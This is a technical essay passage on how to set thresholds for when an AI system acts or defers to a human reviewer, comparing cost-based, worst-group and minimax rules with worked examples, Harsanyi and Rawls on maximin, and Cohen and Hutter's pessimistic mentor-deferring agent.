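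Calibration data alone cannot determine how much future data will differ, so Rahman and colleagues consider the total variation bound useful only when the distance is known or has a tight limit. Unlabelled data can help a little. If the confidence scores from two past years differ by a distance of 8%, the full distributions differ by at least that much. But a change in how often confident answers are right may leave the scores unchanged, so the comparison can't provide a safe upper limit. Choosing an f-divergence radius is difficult for the same reason, and Duchi and Namkoong could offer only heuristics based on past variation.

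With some labels from the new distribution, recalibrating is usually better than guessing a radius. In the experiments on the hierarchical method, the researchers also moved a single threshold for Llama from MMLU-Pro to ARC. With the old threshold, the model answered 28.8% of the new questions. After calibrating on 25 new questions, it answered none, because even a perfect record on 25 questions can't certify a 10% limit with 95% confidence. After calibrating on 100, it answered 55.9%, and after 500 it answered 70.4%, about the same as when all the calibration data came from ARC.

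## Whether a worst-case target suits a deferral threshold

Calibration can keep an error rate below a ceiling, but someone still has to decide whether the error rate is the right quantity to limit. Each deferral takes a person's time to avoid a possible mistake, and whether that is worthwhile depends on how likely the mistake is and how much harm it would do.

### One example under five rules

Suppose a system handles routine, noisy and grave cases. It is often wrong about noisy cases, but each of those mistakes causes only a small loss. It is almost always right about grave cases, but a mistake there causes 100 times as much loss. The system can tell which group a case belongs to, and cases within a group are equally difficult. Asking a person adds a loss of 1, and the person is always right.

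| | Routine | Noisy | Grave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of cases | 90% | 8% | 2% |
| Error rate if the system acts | 1% | 20% | 0.5% |
| Cost of a mistake | 10 | 10 | 1,000 |
| Expected cost of acting | 0.10 | 2.00 | 5.00 |
| Cost of asking a person | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Five rules for choosing which groups to defer give different results:

- **Average error of at most 3%.** Acting on every case gives an average error of 2.5%, so the system never defers. The cost per case is 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.08 × 2 + 0.02 × 5 = 0.35.
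- **Worst-group error of at most 5%.** The system defers only the noisy cases, which lowers the cost to 0.27. It still acts on grave cases, because their error rate is the lowest of the three.
- **Lowest expected cost.** The system defers the noisy and grave cases, since acting on either costs more than 1. The cost is 0.19.
- **Minimax cost.** Deferring the noisy and grave cases brings the highest expected cost of any group down to 1. Deferring the routine cases as well leaves that maximum at 1, so this rule also permits deferring everything, at a cost of 1.00.
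- **Minimax regret.** Deferring a routine case costs 0.9 more than acting on it, so the system acts on routine cases and defers the rest. The cost is again 0.19, and no group has any regret.

The worst-group error target beats the average target here only because mistakes on noisy cases cause enough loss to justify a review. If each mistake caused a loss of 4 instead of 10, acting on a noisy case would lose 0.8 on average, but the same target would make the system send the case for review, at a loss of 1.

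### Chow's rule

The standard result on when to defer comes from Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*. The confidence threshold depends on the costs. If a mistake costs $c$ and a review costs $d$, acting on a case with error probability $p$ costs $pc$ on average, so the system should defer when

$$p > \frac{d}{c}.$$

Deferring the cases most likely to be wrong gives the fewest mistakes possible at a given deferral rate, because any other rule would have to accept some cases that are more likely to be wrong than others it defers.

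In the example, $d/c$ is 10% for routine and noisy cases but 0.1% for grave ones. The system therefore needs 90% confidence to act on the first two groups and 99.9% to act on a grave case. Its confidence on grave cases is 99.5%, so it should defer them. A single threshold can't defer grave cases without also deferring routine ones, where confidence is only 99%. The best single threshold defers only the noisy cases and gives a loss of 0.27.

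Giving each group its own ceiling can therefore repair a worst-group error target, with limits such as 10% for ordinary mistakes and 0.1% for grave ones. Wald (1950), in *Statistical Decision Functions*, considered such limits reasonable when mistakes differ in kind, as when some kill people and others only lose money. Unlike Chow's rule, which applies to each case, a ceiling still applies to a group's average. Suppose half of a group's cases have a 1% chance of error and the other half 15%. The group's average of 8% meets a 10% ceiling, but under Chow's rule the system should defer the second half.

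Chow also shows that the error rate can be calculated from how the deferral rate changes with the threshold. If raising the permitted error probability from 10% to 11% makes the system accept another 2% of all cases, it will get about a tenth of those wrong, adding errors on about 0.2% of all cases. This calculation requires accurate probabilities but no labelled cases.

*Multiple Reject Thresholds* shows that Chow's rule is not optimal when the estimated probabilities contain errors, and proposes separate thresholds for different classes. The confident mistakes that Jones and colleagues found on small groups are errors of this kind. Even someone who sets thresholds by cost should therefore measure each group's error rate instead of relying on the model's confidence.

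### A different mix and a fallible reviewer

Now suppose that grave cases rise from 2% to 20% and routine cases fall to 72%. In a separate variation, the original mix stays the same but the person gets 15% of noisy cases wrong. The table gives the cost per case under each rule, with minimax cost taken at its most cautious:

| Rule | Original example | 20% grave cases | Person errs on noisy cases |
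|---|---|---|---|
| Average error up to 3% | 0.35 | 1.23 | 0.35 |
| Worst-group error up to 5% | 0.27 | 1.15 | 0.39 |
| Lowest expected cost | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| Minimax cost, deferring wherever permitted | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.08 |
| Minimax regret | 0.19 | 0.35 | 0.27 |

The change in mix doesn't alter any of the decisions. Average error falls slightly, from 2.5% to 2.4%, while the loss from acting everywhere more than triples. The average-error rule would change its decision only if noisy cases replaced enough routine cases to exceed about 10.6% of the total. The other rules compare acting with asking separately in each group, so a group's share doesn't affect their decisions.

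If the reviewer errs 15% of the time, deferring a noisy case has an expected cost of 1 + 0.15 × 10 = 2.5, while acting on it has an expected cost of 2. Minimising expected cost, maximum cost or maximum regret therefore means acting on noisy cases, as it does whenever the reviewer's error rate exceeds 10%. If the 5% ceiling counts only the system's own mistakes, the system keeps deferring noisy cases and does worse than if it acted on every case. If the ceiling also counts the reviewer's mistakes, no policy can meet it.

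Singh, Srikantha and Lakhanpal (2026), in *Cost-Sensitive Conformal Prediction and Human-in-the-Loop Abstention*, account for reviewers' mistakes in the same way. Assuming an infallible reviewer, they also calculate a break-even price for reviews by dividing the saving in the cost of mistakes by the share of cases deferred. Deferring the noisy cases and the grave cases, which together make up 10% of all cases, saves 0.26 per case overall, so the break-even price is 2.6. But this price is an average over the deferred cases, so one group may not be worth deferring even when a review costs less than 2.6. At a price of 2.3, deferring both groups costs 0.32, less than acting everywhere, but deferring only the grave cases costs 0.30.

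Organisations may prefer a reliability target because they can measure mistakes more easily than they can price them. In *READY or Not*, Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026) choose the cheapest oversight policy that meets such a target, then test it on new cases. In their trial on 750 clinical audits, GPT-5.4 and Sonnet 5 were almost equally accurate on their own, at 72.8% and 72.5%, but to qualify at a 76% target, people had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5.

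The operating cost in this method covers running the system and paying for oversight, so a 97% reliability target in the three-group example would let the system act everywhere. Chatrath and colleagues allow an additional limit on tail risk, such as CVaR, when the severity of failures matters. The average loss in the worst 1% of cases is 19.9 if the system acts everywhere, 19.1 if it defers only noisy cases, and 10 if it defers only grave cases. A limit of 10 would force the system to defer the grave cases, but someone still has to specify how severe each kind of mistake is.

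### Groups the system can and cannot see

A system can apply a separate threshold to a group only if it can identify the group when it decides whether to defer. The size of a payment or the scanner that produced an image may be available at that point, but a patient's disease subtype may not be. Groups that the system cannot tell apart have to share a threshold.

Suppose the system in the original example can recognise noisy cases but can't tell grave cases from routine ones. Grave cases make up 2.2% of the combined pool of grave and routine cases, so acting on a case from the pool costs 0.21 on average. Total expected cost is lowest, at 0.27, when the system acts on the pool and defers the noisy cases. If grave cases rise to 20% of all cases, acting on a case from the pool costs 1.17 on average, and the system should defer the whole pool. The switch from acting to deferring comes when grave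 cases reach 18.4% of the pool.

If the groups are visible and their costs and error rates are known, the best decision for each group is the same under any mix of groups. Uncertainty about the mix is therefore a much stronger argument for a worst-case rule when the groups are hidden.

When the groups are hidden, however, both minimax rules defer every case. Acting on the pool has a worst expected cost of 5 and a worst regret of 4, compared with 1 and 0.9 for deferring it. Minimax regret removed the indifference about routine cases only because the system could recognise those cases.

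Limiting the mix avoids this. If grave cases never exceed 10% of the pool, the expected loss from acting is at most 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.1 × 5 = 0.59, so the system should act even under the worst permitted mix. The choice of limit matters more here than whether the target is loss or regret.

Making the group partly identifiable also helps. Suppose a screening model flags 5% of the pool and catches 90% of the grave cases. Deferring the flagged cases as well as the noisy ones lowers the total cost from 0.27 to 0.22. Flagging a case is worthwhile whenever its chance of being grave exceeds 18.4%.

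When the hidden group is the correct label itself, Singh and colleagues use a separate probability threshold for each possible label. A label is a candidate if its probability meets its threshold, and the system defers unless there is exactly one candidate. Suppose the threshold is 3% for "fraud" and 95% for "not fraud". A payment with a 4% chance of fraud goes to a person because both labels are candidates, while a payment with a 1% chance is labeled "not fraud". On 15 datasets, this method kept the correct label as a candidate for the rare class 61.7 percentage points more often, on average, than a single threshold did. It works because the model already estimates the probability of every label, which it doesn't do for an attribute that nobody has recorded.

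None of these methods protects groups that nobody has thought of, although the most serious past mistakes are a good place to look for such groups.

### Acting without knowing the mix

Wald thought a minimax solution reasonable when the decision-maker doesn't know how likely the possibilities are. He also showed that, under general conditions, it minimises the average risk under a *least favourable* distribution. In the hidden-group example, that distribution can be any mix in which grave cases make up at least 18.4% of the pool. A hospital that minimises the maximum loss therefore decides as if grave cases were more than eight times as common as they are.

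Wald calls a decision rule admissible if no other rule does at least as well in every situation and better in at least one. When all three groups are visible, deferring everything is minimax but not admissible, because acting on routine cases lowers their loss and leaves the other groups' losses unchanged. Savage (1972), in *Foundations of Statistics*, considered it inexcusable not to choose an admissible minimax option when there is one. This principle rules out blanket deferral in the three-group example, even if the objective doesn't use regret.

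Savage also objected that minimising the maximum loss can mean ignoring evidence. His example is a person with a ladder that may be defective. Replacing it means a loss of 1 either way. Using it brings a gain of 1 if it is sound and an injury, counted as a loss of 10, if it isn't. A person who minimises the maximum loss replaces the ladder, no matter how strongly tests suggest that it is sound. A system that can always ask a person at a fixed loss is in the same position.

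The tests become worth having if the owner minimizes worst-case regret instead. If the ladder is sound, always replacing it has a regret of 2, because the owner pays 1 and loses a benefit of 1. Suppose a test is right 95% of the time. If the owner replaces the ladder only when it fails the test, the expected regret is 0.05 × 9 = 0.45 for a defective ladder and 0.05 × 2 = 0.10 for a sound one. The worst expected regret falls from 2 to 0.45.

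Minimising the maximum regret still ignores what people know about probabilities. Savage considered an even-money bet that car engines would be obsolete in America by 1970. Under this rule, one would toss a coin to decide whether to take the bet, although he thought readers would consider betting against obsolescence a sound investment. In the hidden-group example, a system that may randomise minimises its worst regret by deferring a random 82% of the pool, whatever the actual share of grave cases.

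A very small improvement in the worst case can also make other cases much worse. One of Savage's examples is estimating a coin's chance of heads from 100,000 tosses. The minimax estimate's expected squared error is about 0.6% lower than the observed proportion's when the chance is exactly one half, but 55% higher when the chance is 80%.

Chernoff identified another problem with minimax regret: adding an option can change which of the existing options has the lowest worst-case regret. Agarwal and Zhang's three models show this. Minimax regret selects the second model when all three are available, but it selects the third if the first is removed, even though the first was a poor choice.

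Savage replied that nobody claims the rule finds the best option. He defended it as a rule of thumb for situations where its worst regret is small compared with the loss a serious alternative could plausibly cause. By that standard, the case for deferring the hidden pool is weak here, since the worst regret is 0.9 for deferring and 4 for acting. If a grave mistake meant a loss of 100,000 instead of 1,000, the worst regret of acting would be 499, and a cautious threshold would be much easier to defend.

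### Harsanyi, Rawls and fairness between groups

The best-known dispute about worst-case reasoning is over maximin, the rule of choosing the option with the best worst outcome. Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality*, imagines someone in New York choosing between a dull, badly paid job there and an excellent one in Chicago. Taking the Chicago job requires a flight, which could crash. Under maximin, the person must take the New York job, however unlikely a crash is. Harsanyi argues that it is irrational to let an unlikely event determine a decision regardless of its probability.

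The objection applies only partly to worst-group rules. They average over outcomes within each group, so they don't treat every routine case as a certain mistake. However, they ignore how common each group is. Even if only one case in a million in the hidden pool were grave, minimising the maximum loss would mean deferring the whole pool.

Harsanyi mainly criticized the philosopher John Rawls, who argued that people should judge a society's basic institutions by the prospects of its worst-off members. According to Rawls, rational people would choose this *difference principle* if they didn't know their own position in society. Harsanyi replied that the principle would require giving the only dose of an antibiotic to a dying cancer patient, whose life it would prolong by a few months, instead of to an otherwise healthy patient whom it would cure.

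The same problem arises when reviewers' time is limited. Suppose reviewers can cover only one of two equally large groups. Review lowers the loss per case from 8 to 7.5 in the first group and from 5 to 1 in the second. Minimising the maximum loss means assigning the reviewers to the first group, where they hardly help, whereas minimising the maximum regret or the expected loss means assigning them to the second.

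Rawls responded that maximin was a principle for large-scale institutions and didn't apply to how a doctor should treat patients. Harsanyi answered that his own examples didn't depend on scale, since a health service must make the same choice for hundreds of thousands of people. Either way, the difference principle is weak support for a worst-group error target, because Rawls did not intend it for decisions as small as one hospital's threshold, and the group with the highest error rate need not be the worst off.

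There is still a fairness argument for a worst-case target, and it doesn't depend on uncertainty. *Some Reasons for the Maximin Criterion* (Rawls, 1974) calls the maximin criterion for fair distribution and the maximin rule for choice under uncertainty "two very different things", and gives reasons for the first that don't depend on the second. *The Rawls-Harsanyi dispute* (Moehler, 2018) traces the disagreement between Rawls and Harsanyi to different moral ideals rather than a mistake in decision theory. So a hospital that knows exactly how common each group is could still hold that saving time on routine patients doesn't justify a 20% error rate for a small group.

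That view supports a minimum standard for every group more clearly than it supports maximin. Once every group meets the standard, the hospital can minimise expected cost. A group's error rate can be low just because the system sends most of its members to a slow queue, so the standard should also cover delays and reviewers' mistakes.

Harsanyi accepted maximin as an approximation in practical work such as setting tax rates, partly because it requires fewer detailed comparisons between people's gains and losses. A worst-group error target has a similar advantage, since nobody has to put a number on how serious a mistake is. Such a target works best when mistakes are about equally serious in every group.

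### A pessimistic agent that defers to a mentor

Irreversible harm is a further reason for caution, because the system can't learn from a fatal mistake in time to prevent it. A large enough loss can represent such harm, as in the example, but only if someone has foreseen it. Cohen and Hutter (2020), in *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism*, design a theoretical agent for cases where nobody has foreseen the harm. The agent takes the worst case over *world-models* (possible descriptions of how its environment responds to its actions) rather than over groups.

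The agent gives each world-model a probability and updates it as observations arrive. At each step it takes the most probable models in order until their total probability exceeds a chosen level $\beta$. If $\mathcal{M}_t^\beta$ is this set and $V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t})$ is the expected discounted reward of a policy $\pi$ under model $\nu$, given the history so far, the agent follows

$$\pi_t^\beta = \arg\max_\pi \min_{\nu \in \mathcal{M}_t^\beta} V_\nu^\pi(h_{<t}).$$

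Suppose four models have probabilities of 60%, 30%, 8% and 2%. One plan has values of 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0 under these models, and another has a value of 0.5 under all four. With $\beta = 0.95$, the agent considers only the first three models and chooses the first plan. With $\beta = 0.99$, it considers all four and chooses the second. The agent therefore ignores some very unlikely possibilities, which partly answers Harsanyi's objection. However, probabilities have no further effect within the chosen set.

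The agent can also let a mentor, such as a human, choose the action. To decide, it draws one world-model and one model of the mentor's behaviour at random according to their current probabilities. Let $X_t$ be the value of that mentor's policy in that world, $Y_t$ the worst-case value of the agent's own best policy, and $Z_t$ a positive random number. The agent defers if

$$X_t > Y_t + Z_t \quad \text{or} \quad Y_t = 0.$$

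If $X_t = 0.9$, $Y_t = 0.5$ and $Z_t$ is uniform between 0 and 2, for example, it defers with a probability of 20%.

Cohen and Hutter prove that, with probability 1, the value of the agent's policy eventually at least matches the mentor's and the probability of deferring approaches zero. Their safety result concerns any event $E$ that a program could recognise within certain limits on time and memory. With a probability of at least

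$$1 - \frac{1-\beta}{c_E\, w(\mu)},$$

the agent never causes $E$ for the first time. Unless $E$ has already happened, it can happen only on a step where the mentor chooses the action. Here $w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the true world-model, and $c_E$ is a positive constant that depends on the event.

The proof uses a model that matches the true world until $E$ happens and then predicts zero reward forever. If $\beta$ is high enough, this model stays in the agent's set of models, so any action that causes $E$ has a worst-case value of zero. The agent then either finds an action with a positive worst-case value or defers. This protection doesn't require anyone to define $E$ for the agent, whereas worst-group targets can't protect unnamed groups in this way.

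The result requires the true world-model to be among those the agent considers, along with every other model computable within the same limits. The convergence results also require the agent's set of mentor models to include the mentor's true policy, and observed rewards to stay above some positive minimum. The method is intractable except for very simple sets of models, and the results don't establish how long convergence takes. The mentor could also cause the event.

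It is also hard to know how large $\beta$ should be. The product $c_E w(\mu)$ is the initial probability of the model used in the proof. If this probability is one in a million, guaranteeing a 99% chance of safety requires $\beta$ to be within $10^{-8}$ of 1. Nobody can check this probability for an event that has not been described.

An ordinary deferral system can still use the worst case over plausible values instead of a single estimate. In the three-group example, acting on grave cases is worthwhile only if their error rate is below 0.1%. Suppose the system records what it would have done on each deferred grave case, and its first 1,000 answers all agree with the reviewer's. The estimated error rate is zero, but the 95% upper bound is 0.3%, so the expected loss from acting could still be as high as 3 per case and the system should keep deferring. The bound would fall below 0.1% only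 after 2,995 cases without a mistake. At the example's true error rate of 0.5%, the system would almost certainly make a mistake before then, while a person was still checking its answers.
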